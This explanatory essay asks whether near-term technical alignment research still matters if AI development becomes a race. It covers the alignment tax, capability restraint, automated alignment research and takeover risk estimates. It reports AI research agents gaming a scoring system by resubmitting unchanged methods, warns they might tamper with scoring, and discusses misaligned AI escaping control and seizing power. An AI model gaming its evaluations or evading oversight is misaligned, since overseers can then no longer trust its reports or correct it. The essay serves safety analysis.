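# Is technical alignment work useless if AI development becomes uncooperative?

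## What does the argument claim?

Technical alignment work is research on how to build, test and understand artificial intelligence (AI) systems so that they are aligned, meaning they try to do what their developers or users intend. Researchers design training methods, look for hidden aims in existing models, test models for dangerous abilities, and build safeguards that limit what a misbehaving system can do. The term excludes work on law, policy and diplomacy. Much of the research is preparation for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can pursue complex goals over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The worry is that AGI with the wrong goals would resist human control, gather power, and leave humanity disempowered or extinct. "Near-term" work here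 means technical alignment work that researchers do now, before the systems that pose the largest risks exist.

A safety method lowers risk only if whoever builds the dangerous system applies it, and the builders are competitors. In 2024, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the White House later put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. Anyone who expects more of this has grounds for a pessimistic argument about the research itself:

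1. AI development may become uncooperative.
2. Developers in a race will not use what safety researchers produce, or cannot afford to.
3. So near-term technical alignment work achieves little in a race.
4. Researchers should judge work by what it achieves.
5. So they can leave races out when they decide what to work on.

This argument is a reconstruction. Different people have made its claims for different purposes. None of the writers discussed below holds all five, and several would reject the conclusion. Premises 1 to 3 are about usefulness, and the step from 4 to 5 is an inference about planning. A person can accept either part and reject the other.

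### Degrees of rivalry

Premise 1 is modest because it requires only that a race be possible. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes companies as cooperating when each develops AI responsibly on the understanding that the others will too. On this account, responsible development includes a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project that fails a safety standard. Development is uncooperative, or a race, to the degree that developers or states put being first above shared limits and do not trust their rivals to keep any.

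At the mild end, companies compete commercially but keep some norms in common, for instance about testing a model before release. Askell and colleagues think such norms last longest where developers trust one another, where everyone gains a lot if all cooperate and loses a lot if nobody does, and where a lone cheat wins little and a lone cooperator risks little. Government can help. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation of rival companies, because one ordinary function of a state is to settle coordination problems that private actors leave alone. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, an AI developer, and writes in his own name.)

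Commercial rivalry gets harsher when those norms lapse and each company assumes that the others cut corners. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes two versions of this from a safety researcher's perspective. The "rushed reasonable developer" cares about the risk but is too rushed to apply safety measures carefully. The "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at such measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. Shlegeris, who researches safeguards against misbehaving AI, expects conditions like these. He thinks companies are unlikely to meet the stricter standard he also describes, under which a developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment.

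When states compete, no government has authority over them. Those who want to race seek a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough to permit world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a government as racing when its main motive in AI is to reach AGI before others. In the most extreme case, which Shlegeris calls the existential war regime, one side considers losing the war to its enemy as bad as losing the world to AI.

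This scale does not distinguish restraint from cooperation, though the two usually go together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous. Its *Summary* (2026) sorts possible futures into four trajectories: an international effort to build an "off switch" for AI and perhaps use it, an American national project to build superintelligence first, light regulation that mostly lets companies do as they choose, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. In the standoff, states may hold AI development back without agreeing on anything.

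It is also uncertain whether a full race is coming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that one had begun, although the rhetoric had moved in that direction. They explain that those who favour racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If both hold back, each gets 3 units of benefit; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Carlsmith doubts that the incentives must work this way. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush then has reason to rush too. If it expects the rival to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so it can easily be better off holding back as well. Both sides rushing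 and both sides holding back are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends partly on what each side believes about the other. He adds that a government that does not believe in the danger would rush in any case.

### What it costs to be safe

The second premise combines two obstacles. A developer may have no interest in a safety method, or may want it but be unable to bear the cost. This cost is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The tax can take the form of money, delay or lost performance. As an example of lost performance, Askell and colleagues describe a speed limit that makes a self-driving car safer but slower. Delay harms a developer most when being first brings large rewards. They concede that the rewards may be smaller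 in AI, since late entrants in many markets learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also point out that an AI race may have no finishing line, in which case the leader would have to defend its lead year after year and the pressure to save time would continue.

How large a tax a developer can accept depends on how much time it has. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders the possibilities by political will. Strong international cooperation would allow about ten years for safety work (Plan A), and a determined US government might secure one to three (Plan B). A leading company acting alone could use its lead over competitors, perhaps two to nine months (Plan C). Under Plan D, a small team inside a mostly indifferent company works with whatever computing power it can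 get, and under Plan E there is almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that someone can think the risk rises steeply as cooperation declines and still think the work is worth doing.

Shlegeris thinks safety work could substantially reduce the risk even inside a careless company. He imagines ten worried people there, with perhaps 3% of its computing power and no authority to slow anyone else down, using methods that need few resources and are easy to comply with. Commenters on his essay were less sure. One argued that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's workflow alone, and put the likely share of computing power nearer 0.3%. If the commenter is right, premise 2 is close to true of the careless company. *Want to win the AGI race?* makes a different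 objection, that even someone who cares only about winning should invest in alignment. People may refuse to let a company deploy AGI until they are confident that it will not destroy the world, and an unsolved alignment problem would then hold the company back. This objection applies only where somebody has the power to refuse.

Some safety work also requires what Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, named capability restraint, the ability to steer, slow or stop AI development when necessary for safety. In his model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. Safety research extends the range, and evaluation tracks where the range and the frontier lie. Restraint keeps the frontier inside the range until the research catches up. A single company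 can exercise restraint by using a lead to do safety work or by dropping out of the race, but a short lead gives it little time, and if it drops out, its rivals carry on. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use Carlsmith's term in the closest published argument to premises 2 and 3, that much safety research depends on restraint and that racing weakens it. They conclude that the research becomes "much less useful" rather than useless, and they advise against racing but not against doing the research.

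### Three meanings of "useless"

Premise 3 can be true for different reasons. The simplest is that nobody uses the work, which is the only case Premise 2 describes. For example, a company might not adopt a published training method because doing so would take three months, or it might release a model even though an evaluation showed that the model is dangerous.

Even if developers use the work, other effects could outweigh its benefit. For example, a company might adopt a better safeguard, feel safer, and deploy a more powerful system sooner than it otherwise would have. This is risk compensation, taking more risk because an activity has become safer, and in principle it could cancel the whole benefit. Since this problem arises when a safeguard succeeds, proof that companies adopt safety tools would not rule it out.

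Finally, alignment work may be used and work as intended, but still not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause one: misaligned AGI takes over; people use an obedient AGI to dominate the world; a state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI; smaller disruptions accumulate until society collapses; or competition pushes people to gradually hand over power to systems that each behave as intended. Aligning every frontier system would by itself prevent only the first, though they allow that aligned AI might help with the others. Whether that makes alignment work "useless" depends on how likely a takeover by misaligned AGI was to begin with.

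Testing the first meaning requires evidence about what developers adopt, the second about how they behave afterwards, and the third about what can still go wrong when their systems are aligned. The questions below cover them in that order.

The underlying disagreement is about whether technical alignment work and cooperation are what economists call complements or substitutes. If they are complements, each is worth more when the other is plentiful, so the research loses its value in a race. If they are substitutes, each is worth more when the other is scarce, so the research is worth most in a race.

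Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly treat technical work and cooperation as complements. The best-known case for treating them as substitutes is *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on Arbital by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that strong technical solutions can compensate for weak social ones, and that AI that is both safe and as efficient as any rival system would address the most serious concerns however badly society coordinates. He still expects any solution to need progress on both. The answer may well depend on the kind of research. A warning that a model is dangerous helps only if someone is able to halt work on it, while an improvement in training with no drawbacks for developers may not require anyone to hold back.

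### From usefulness to planning

Few people would dispute premise 4, at least if "what it achieves" includes indirect effects, such as evidence that persuades a government to act. But even if the usefulness claim is also true, premise 5 does not follow without further assumptions, because achieving little is different from achieving nothing. If races are likely, or much more dangerous than cooperative development, a small reduction of risk in a race could have more expected value than a large reduction under cooperation.

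Conversely, a researcher could accept the planning rule, and agree to ignore every scenario in which the work makes no difference, but deny that races are such scenarios. Records of racing companies adopting safety tools would be evidence against the usefulness claim but not against the rule.

Premise 5 is the hardest to find a defender for. Shlegeris worries that much AI safety planning concentrates on optimistic scenarios in which a responsible developer has a substantial lead, so people may plan as if something like premise 5 were true without arguing for it. He wants more planning for the bad scenarios. Greenblatt prioritises Plans C and D, where there is no international agreement to rely on, and *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* calls for plans that cover several possible futures at once. Its leading example is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which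 considers four scenarios and favours the one with an international off switch. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare for international agreements. This is close to planning for cooperation, but they argue for it from the danger of the alternatives, without any premise that technical work is worthless in a race.

Some people do want to stop most technical alignment work. In a 2024 strategy update, which Carlsmith quotes, MIRI reported that its leading figures Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. That reason would apply even if AI developers cooperated perfectly. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported research on interpreting what happens inside AI models, so the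 view may be less absolute than it sounds. Carlsmith himself thinks that restraint deserves serious effort, but that giving up on technical progress for its sake would be a mistake even if alignment turns out to be difficult.

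## Which kinds of safety work lose their value in a race, and which keep it?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the strongest published case that a race devalues safety research. They address people who want to race to AGI and expect technical research to keep the race safe. They argue that racing weakens this research because developers cannot act on safety warnings, researchers have less time at each stage of AI development, and companies move people and computing power to other work.

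### Warnings and the power to stop

In Carlsmith's model, a developer is safe as long as its capability frontier (what it has built) stays inside its safety range (what it could build safely). Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where toxic slime covers some of the ground and releases poison gas when touched. Safety research is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime has melted. Explorers who cannot stop walking get little from the flashlight, just as a developer that will release its next system whatever happens gains almost nothing by learning that the system is dangerous.

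A lot of safety research is useful only if someone can act on its findings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list tests for dangerous abilities (such as deception), forecasts of AI progress, and alignment audits, which check whether a model has aims that its developers did not intend. They also include research on oversight, meaning ways to know how a system behaves and why. If overseers discover that a system is acting maliciously, for example, that helps only if someone can then restrain it.

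A developer can often respond usefully to a warning by repairing the system, as well as by stopping. In a plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, staff audit a model while they are still training it. If they see signs of misalignment, they look quickly for the rough cause, rewind the last stage of training as far as necessary, and try again using what they have learned. The company stays in the race and is delayed for as long as the retraining takes. A developer that would refuse to pause for a year might well accept that delay. Carlsmith similarly notes that the explorers in his cave can steer around a patch of slime as well as wait for it to melt.

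Under the plan, if attempts at repair keep failing in the same way, staff are to change course and try to explain why alignment does not seem achievable. From then on, the audits help only if the company holds back. The audits therefore depend on restraint, most of all for dangers that nobody knows how to fix.

The model is also simplest for a single developer. Carlsmith points out that when there are several, each has its own frontier and its own safety range, and one developer's caution does not make another cautious. An audit inside a careful company therefore does not make a careless rival safer, but a published method for fixing what audits find could extend the safety range of both.

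### Less time and fewer people

Safety research takes time, even when it doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of AI development. Researchers then have half as long to use each generation of AI systems for safety research before a more powerful one replaces it. As a result, they have done less safety research by the time AI reaches any given level of capability than they would have without the race.

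Invented numbers can give a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose the safety range starts 2 units above the capability frontier and grows by 1 unit a year. Without a race, the frontier grows by 1.5 units a year, so the gap shrinks by half a unit a year and closes after 4 years. With a race, the frontier grows by 3 units a year, so the gap shrinks by 2 units a year and closes after 1 year.

Now suppose researchers finish a piece of work at the outset that extends the safety range by 2 units. Without a race it buys 4 more years, and with a race it buys 1. The general rule is

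extra time = r / (f − s)

where r is the number of units the research adds, f is the yearly growth of the frontier and s is the yearly growth of the safety range. A faster race makes the extra time shorter, but it never makes it zero.

The race removes less of the research's value if we measure how powerful AI can become before it is unsafe, instead of how long that takes. Suppose the frontier starts at 0 and overtakes the safety range at 6 units without a race and at 3 units with one. The extra research raises those levels to 12 and 6, a gain of 6 units without a race and 3 with one. The race therefore removes half of the research's value in capability, compared with three quarters of its value in years. However fast the race gets, research that adds 2 units to the safety range lets developers go at least 2 units further before they leave it.

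Research that speeds up later research loses more of its value in a race. Suppose a tool makes the safety range grow by 1.5 units a year instead of 1. Without a race, the tool prevents the frontier from ever catching up, but in a race it delays that by only 4 months, from 1 year to 1 year and 4 months.

An extra year can be valuable even if the frontier still overtakes the safety range and nobody stops, because people can use it to do more research or persuade a government to act. It would be worthless if nothing else changed during that time. The numbers also make the boundary look sharper than it is. Carlsmith notes that safety is a matter of degree and that one can draw the line at any chosen probability of failure. On that reading, a frontier beyond the safety range brings more risk than the developer's chosen standard allows, and a smaller overshoot is still better than a larger one.

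Competition also changes what people work on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a racing developer to put most of its human and AI labour into making its systems more capable and fending off rivals. If this halves the growth of the safety range in the illustration, to 0.5 units a year, the frontier overtakes the range after just under 10 months instead of 12.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that nobody knows how much labour the core technical problems need, and they conclude that a racer is betting on the problems being comparatively easy. This is a good reason not to race, but a weaker reason to think the research is useless once a race has begun. If the problems are easy, the reduced research effort may be enough. If no feasible amount of research would solve them, the race has not prevented a solution. Losing research labour does the most damage when the problems are hard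 but solvable, which is also when each remaining researcher can contribute most.

Both losses, of time and of labour, mainly affect research done during the race, and near-term work is done before it. If a company later moves its safety researchers to other projects, the work they have already published remains available, although the move may leave nobody with time to apply it.

### When AI systems do the research

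The illustration assumes that the safety range grows independently of the frontier. People who favour racing can reject this assumption for two reasons, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out. First, powerful systems are better to study, because findings about weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. Second, powerful systems can do alignment research themselves.

Suppose this is right, and a race that doubles the growth of the frontier also doubles the growth of the safety range, from 1 unit a year to 2. The frontier then overtakes the safety range after 2 years, at a level of 6 units. Research that adds 2 units to the safety range at the start raises that level to 12. Both levels are the same as without a race. In this version, a race makes the dangerous moment come sooner but does not change how capable AI can safely become.

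Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, safe AI systems speed up safety research, which makes it safe to use more capable systems. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI can help safety research enormously but cannot yet disempower humanity. If developers can hold back only for a limited time, he thinks they should do so during this period, when each month of delay allows the most safety research. He doubts that the sweet spot will last long, if it exists at all.

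There is now some evidence about how well AI systems do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

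For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper on it. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests of the behaviour and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model and never saw the test questions.

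Chen and colleagues hid one test for each behaviour from the agents to check whether the improvements were genuine. The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden test in all ten cases. The researchers also chose some of the top-scoring methods to try on larger models, and these worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had used. They usually reduced the bad behaviour in a simulated audit, in which another program tries to provoke it over several turns of conversation.

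The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, and gave each up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people received $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point did not help.

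The comparison favours the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. Each person had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Still, if finding a fix for a known problem takes two days and costs little, even a developer in a great hurry has time to look for one.

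A smaller experiment comes closer to what a racing company would need. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used about 2,400 training examples, the early Opus model scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The weaker model quickly did a large part of the alignment work on the stronger one, but only for behaviours that the researchers had already named and could measure.

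That restriction is the main limit of the evidence. The agents need a score to improve, and nobody can score a failure they haven't noticed. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive if a developer then trains the model heavily for other tasks. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by luck. None of the cheating affected the methods they reported, but they warn that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself.

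They also warn that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that researchers would need many such runs to observe them reliably. The experiments, by contrast, moved fast because each trial took half an hour. Capability research gets feedback more easily, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability even when AI does both kinds of research. If so, the safety range in the illustration would speed up during a race, but by less than the frontier.

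Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could convince a developer that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden aims. Someone eventually has to judge what all the experiments imply about the next system. This judgement has no clear test of success, and people often get it wrong. Training an AI system to produce research that people approve of removes only the mistakes they notice.

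Their example is ten research papers that each suggest a new system is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing an aim of its own. Ten independent findings would be reassuring, but if all ten rest on one mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, they may provide little more evidence than one. Using AI systems as researchers makes such a shared error more likely, because copies of the same model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. Later experiments would expose the error in most sciences, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, a developer might deploy the system before anyone found it.

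They also worry that people will feel pressure to check large amounts of AI-written research quickly. A race would add to that pressure. Automation would then shift the need for time from producing research to checking it, more than remove that need. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar point in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks that under current race conditions humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI, partly because the systems' work would be too complex for people to understand.

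Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He separates empirical research, which people can check by experiment, from conceptual research, which they check mainly by thinking about it. He expects empirical research to be easier to automate, and he wants to use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. But he also lists too little time and too little investment among the ways the plan could fail, even with AI researchers as good as the best humans. For problems that researchers can already measure, the possibility of automation therefore weakens the argument about time. For other problems, researchers still have to show that AI can do the work in a way that people can trust.

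### Sorting the work

A race affects some kinds of safety research more than others, and four questions help tell them apart. Does the work help only if someone stops? Does it need years? Does it involve much expense, delay or loss of performance for the developer? Could a few staff use it without the rest of the company? The answers in the table are rough judgements, and individual projects will differ.

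| Kind of work | Needs someone to stop? | Needs years? | Costs the developer much? | Can a few staff adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger evaluations | Usually, unless a safeguard can deal with the danger | No | Little to run, possibly a lot to act on | They can run them, but rarely act on them alone |
| Alignment audits | Only if repair fails | No | Some delay for each round of retraining | They can audit, but repair involves the training team |
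| Training methods | No | Some do | Varies widely | Only if the method is simple to add |
| Interpretability | Only when it reveals something nobody can repair | Probably, for a thorough understanding | Mostly researchers' time | Yes, as a tool for their own investigations |
| Basic theory | No | Often | Little, until it leads to a method | No, someone must first turn it into a method |
| Automated alignment research | Not for failures that are easy to measure, perhaps for the rest | Days for some known failures, unknown for the rest | Computing power, and people to check the results | Yes, on a small scale |

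Danger evaluations fit Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument best. They are quick and cheap enough to run even in a race, but their value depends on what someone does with the results. They may also persuade outsiders that restraint is necessary. Training methods fit the argument poorly, because a developer that adopts a better one gets a better-behaved model without having to withhold anything. Whether it will adopt the method depends on the alignment tax.

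Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, can lose or keep its value in a race, depending on what it finds. Evidence that a model has a hidden aim is just one more warning, unless it also shows where the aim comes from, which helps staff repair the model. The auditing plan on Anthropic's blog includes interpretability as one of several ways to find problems.

A race hurts basic theory for a different reason. A proof or a better concept of what alignment requires does not depend on anyone's restraint, but may take years to produce and more years to turn into something a developer can use. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating research that people can check with formal methods, so AI systems might shorten the wait for proofs. He expects conceptual work to be harder to automate, because people can check it mainly by thinking about it. A theorist who expects a race has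 a reason to start early, or to choose problems that could yield a usable method soon. One team can often manage most of the complexity of monitoring and containing AI systems on its own, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that such methods work only up to a certain level of capability.

How much these differences matter depends on how much cooperation is missing. Greenblatt's plans, introduced in the previous section, assume different levels of political will. Plan A allows ten years, which is long enough for some theory to mature, and governments can act if an evaluation goes badly. Plan B allows only one to three years, so slower research may not be ready in time.

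Under Plan C, a leading company has only as much time for safety work as its lead over competitors, perhaps as little as two months. In that time, a team could run about 30 two-day searches like those Chen and colleagues used, one after another. The company could also audit a model, retrain it and audit it again. A warning still has some value, because the company can use its short lead to act on it. A new theory would almost certainly arrive too late unless researchers had already developed it.

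Under Plan D, there is no such lead, and the work falls to a small group like the ten insiders in *Ten people on the inside*. Shlegeris suggests they could gather evidence of danger, put safety measures in place, or try to produce a model that people could reasonably trust with further work. Since their colleagues will remove anything that gets in the way, an evaluation showing that the company should wait will probably change nothing, but an improvement that takes few resources and that nobody else has to think about may survive.

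The ten might not need much computing power. The commenter who expected them to get only 0.3% of the company's total added that people can do useful safety work with that much. The experiments by Chen and colleagues support this, since each trial needed one processor for half an hour. Getting a fix into the company's main model is much harder, because the people who train the model have to agree to it. Adding 2,400 training examples is a small request, but a company in a race would probably go on training the model for other tasks afterwards, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fix would survive that.

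More people who worry about AI risk will work outside an irresponsible AI company than inside it, and Shlegeris wants them to produce "exportable" research that the insiders can use. If one irresponsible company has a clear lead, he suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can use over making their own systems safer. If several companies are level and only some are irresponsible, insiders at the irresponsible ones should concentrate on preventing a disaster there and leave general research to people elsewhere. In both cases, one developer's technical work can be useful to another without any agreement between them.

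Commenters on the essay saw practical obstacles. A company might keep its teams so separate that the ten cannot audit a risky project themselves and have to ask someone on each team to do it. It might also stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it decides they cause trouble, or block research that makes its products look dangerous. One commenter suggested getting around some of this by choosing safety measures that also improve the product, such as catching attempts to misuse it, so that the company has its own reasons to keep them.

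## Can cheap safety methods make up for missing cooperation?

If a safety measure costs a company nothing, the company can adopt it without an agreement with its rivals. Christiano bases his case for technical work on this point. In his Arbital essay, a system is "efficient" if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other system people could build with available technology. It is "safe" if it works the way its users would want, so that they keep effective control over most of the money and influence it gains.

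Efficiency and safety both come in degrees. Christiano measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same job, and its safety by the share of its output that users can expect to keep. Suppose one system is completely safe but costs ten times as much as the cheapest alternative, so it is 10% efficient. Another is fully efficient but only 60% safe, so it diverts 40% of its output to its own aims. A user who wants the largest return will pick the unsafe system, because it leaves them with six times as much for the same money.

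If safe systems were also fully efficient, that temptation would disappear. A few people might still use an unsafe system, for instance because they share its aims, but their investments would grow no faster than everyone else's. This careless minority would therefore stay a minority without any organised effort to contain it. Christiano thinks this would deal with the most serious dangers, though the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has since disagreed with him about whether aligned systems are enough.

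### How a gap grows

If safe systems are less efficient, the difference compounds. Let safe investments grow at a rate g per year, and let unsafe ones be k times as productive, so that they grow at kg. After t years, unsafe investments have grown relative to safe ones by a factor of

e^((k − 1) × g × t)

Take a base growth rate of 3.5% and a period of ten years. With a tenfold advantage, unsafe investments gain a factor of e^3.15, or about 23. With a 10% advantage, they gain a factor of e^0.035, or about 1.04. (These figures assume that growth compounds continuously. If it compounds once a year, the tenfold advantage gives about 14 instead of 23.)

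Christiano's own estimate for a tenfold advantage is higher, at 30 to 1,000 per decade. The formula gives 30 at a base rate of about 3.8%, and 1,000 at about 7.7%. He says the range depends on whether one multiplies the economy's average growth or the return on other capital investments by ten. Because the rate is in the exponent, doubling it squares the result, so a fairly ordinary disagreement about the base rate can turn 30 into nearly 1,000.

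The size of the gap makes an even bigger difference. Suppose unsafe systems start with 1% of all resources, and the base rate is again 3.5%. They would hold half after about 15 years with a tenfold advantage, about 130 years with a twofold advantage, and about 1,300 years with a 10% advantage. AI might speed up the whole economy, which would shorten all of these times. If the base rate were 35% a year, unsafe systems would reach half in only a year and a half with the tenfold advantage, but would still take about 130 years with the 10% advantage.

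The formula does not predict whether society would respond in time. Christiano thinks there is a good chance society can handle a 10% gap, but that it probably cannot handle a tenfold one. Informal cooperation might cover a small gap. He expects researchers to be happier working on projects they think benefit humanity, which would make safe systems slightly better. Regulation would only have to make unsafe systems slightly harder to use, and the most efficient jurisdictions could do that without an international agreement. With a tenfold gap, even a tiny amount of unsafe investment could soon matter globally, so states would have to stop nearly all of it. Christiano compares this to nuclear disarmament and would be surprised if they managed it.

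Christiano makes an exception for very sudden progress. If a project could go from obscurity to radically superhuman AI within weeks, it might take over the world before anyone caught up. A safe system that was ten times less efficient, and so took ten weeks instead of one, might then be acceptable, but only if the project led any rival with an unsafe system by more than nine weeks. At 90% efficiency, a lead of one day would be enough. Christiano thinks this scenario is unlikely, but it shows that a large lead can make up for a large loss of efficiency. The lead of two to nine months that Greenblatt assumes under Plan C would be long enough in most cases.

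### Paying the tax and reducing it

Christiano distinguishes two responses to an alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them act together. The other is to reduce it, by making existing kinds of AI easier to align or by favouring kinds that are already easier to align. Reducing the tax is mostly technical work, and is valuable to the extent that it makes people more likely to accept whatever tax remains.

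Christiano concludes that raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% is worth more than raising it from 1% to 10%. The table below shows how this conclusion depends on cooperation, using made-up chances that society copes with the efficiency gap.

| Efficiency of safe systems | Chance of coping with strong cooperation | Chance of coping with weak cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 0% |
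| 10% | 70% | 2% |
| 90% | 95% | 50% |

With weak cooperation, raising efficiency from 1% to 10% adds only 2 percentage points, because the tax is still far more than anyone will accept, while raising it from 10% to 90% adds 48. With strong cooperation, the same improvements add 30 and 25 points. Research that reduces an enormous tax to a very large one therefore complements cooperation, because it helps more when cooperation is strong. Research that reduces a very large tax to a small one helps more when cooperation is weak, so it substitutes for cooperation.

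If AI improves slowly and many companies stay close together, a method that adds 1% to the cost of training might spread to all of them. Each company has its own reasons to want a system that does as it is told, since it needs to control its products, it could be sued, and its employees don't want a catastrophe. A method that needs a hundred times as much computing power and three more years of testing would be close to useless. Few companies could adopt it and stay in business, and those that did would not make the others safe. The more expensive method has a slightly better chance if one developer is far ahead, because that developer might accept the added expense and delay and still finish first.

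The second premise of the argument against alignment work is that racing developers will not use safety methods or cannot afford to. This is therefore plausible for expensive methods but much weaker for cheap ones. Researchers who expect a race have a reason to spend time making known methods cheaper. They can still work on some expensive methods, because later versions may cost much less than the first.

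### Is one careless developer enough?

The three pillars model gives technical work a smaller role. Its pillars are technical alignment research, careful decisions about what to deploy, and coordination among the developers who could deploy AGI. Together, they need to score 100 points to avoid disaster. The points could be spread fairly evenly, or 90 could come from one pillar, but each pillar has to contribute something. Even a free and simple alignment method helps only if the leading developers recognise that it works and use it.

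A careful company might have an aligned system almost ready when it hears a false report that a rival is about to deploy AGI. It releases the system too early, and the system turns out to be misaligned. Better coordination or faster alignment research could have prevented this. If researchers gave every company a complete solution that was easy to adapt, even badly led companies in fierce competition might use it.

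In this model, technical progress and coordination can replace each other point for point, but whether they are complements or substitutes depends on how close their total is to being enough. Let t be technical progress, c be coordination, and F(t + c) be the chance of success. Suppose F is S-shaped, so the chance rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The effect of extra coordination on the value of extra technical progress is the second derivative, F″(t + c). On the lower part of the curve, this is positive and the two are complements, because more coordination brings success close enough for technical progress to matter. On the upper part, it is negative and they are substitutes, because more coordination makes the technical progress less likely to be needed.

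The pillars can also support each other directly. For example, a reliable technical method for reading an AI system's aims would also make it obvious to executives when they should not deploy it.

The three pillars model assumes that a single deployment of unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, so every developer able to build AGI must adopt a safety method. In Christiano's model, unsafe systems do damage in proportion to the resources they control, so partial adoption can still reduce the damage. Suppose ten developers can build AGI, and each independently adopts a safety method with the same probability. If that probability is 50%, the chance that all ten adopt it is about 0.1%. The chance rises to about 35% if the probability is 90%, and to about 90% if it is 99%.

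If one careless developer is enough to cause disaster, persuading the last few matters most. Raising the probability that each developer adopts a safety method from 90% to 99% then prevents more disasters than raising it from 50% to 90%. If damage is instead proportional to the number of careless developers, the rise from 50% to 90% matters more, because it removes four fifths of the damage. The first comparison assumes that developers decide independently. Real developers face similar costs and laws and copy one another, so a cheap method is more likely to spread to all of them than that assumption implies.

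Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether aligned systems could contain a misaligned one. They might detect it early, defend computer networks against it, or already hold the resources it would need to grow. Containment is more likely to work if the misaligned system is not much more capable than they are. A low alignment tax would help keep that gap small, even if some developers refused to align their systems.

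The hardest case is a developer that will accept no sacrifice for safety. *Alignment Tax*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, uses "No Tax" for the best case, in which aligning a system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. For a developer that cares only about winning, even a 1% tax might be too high.

### What safety measures cost now

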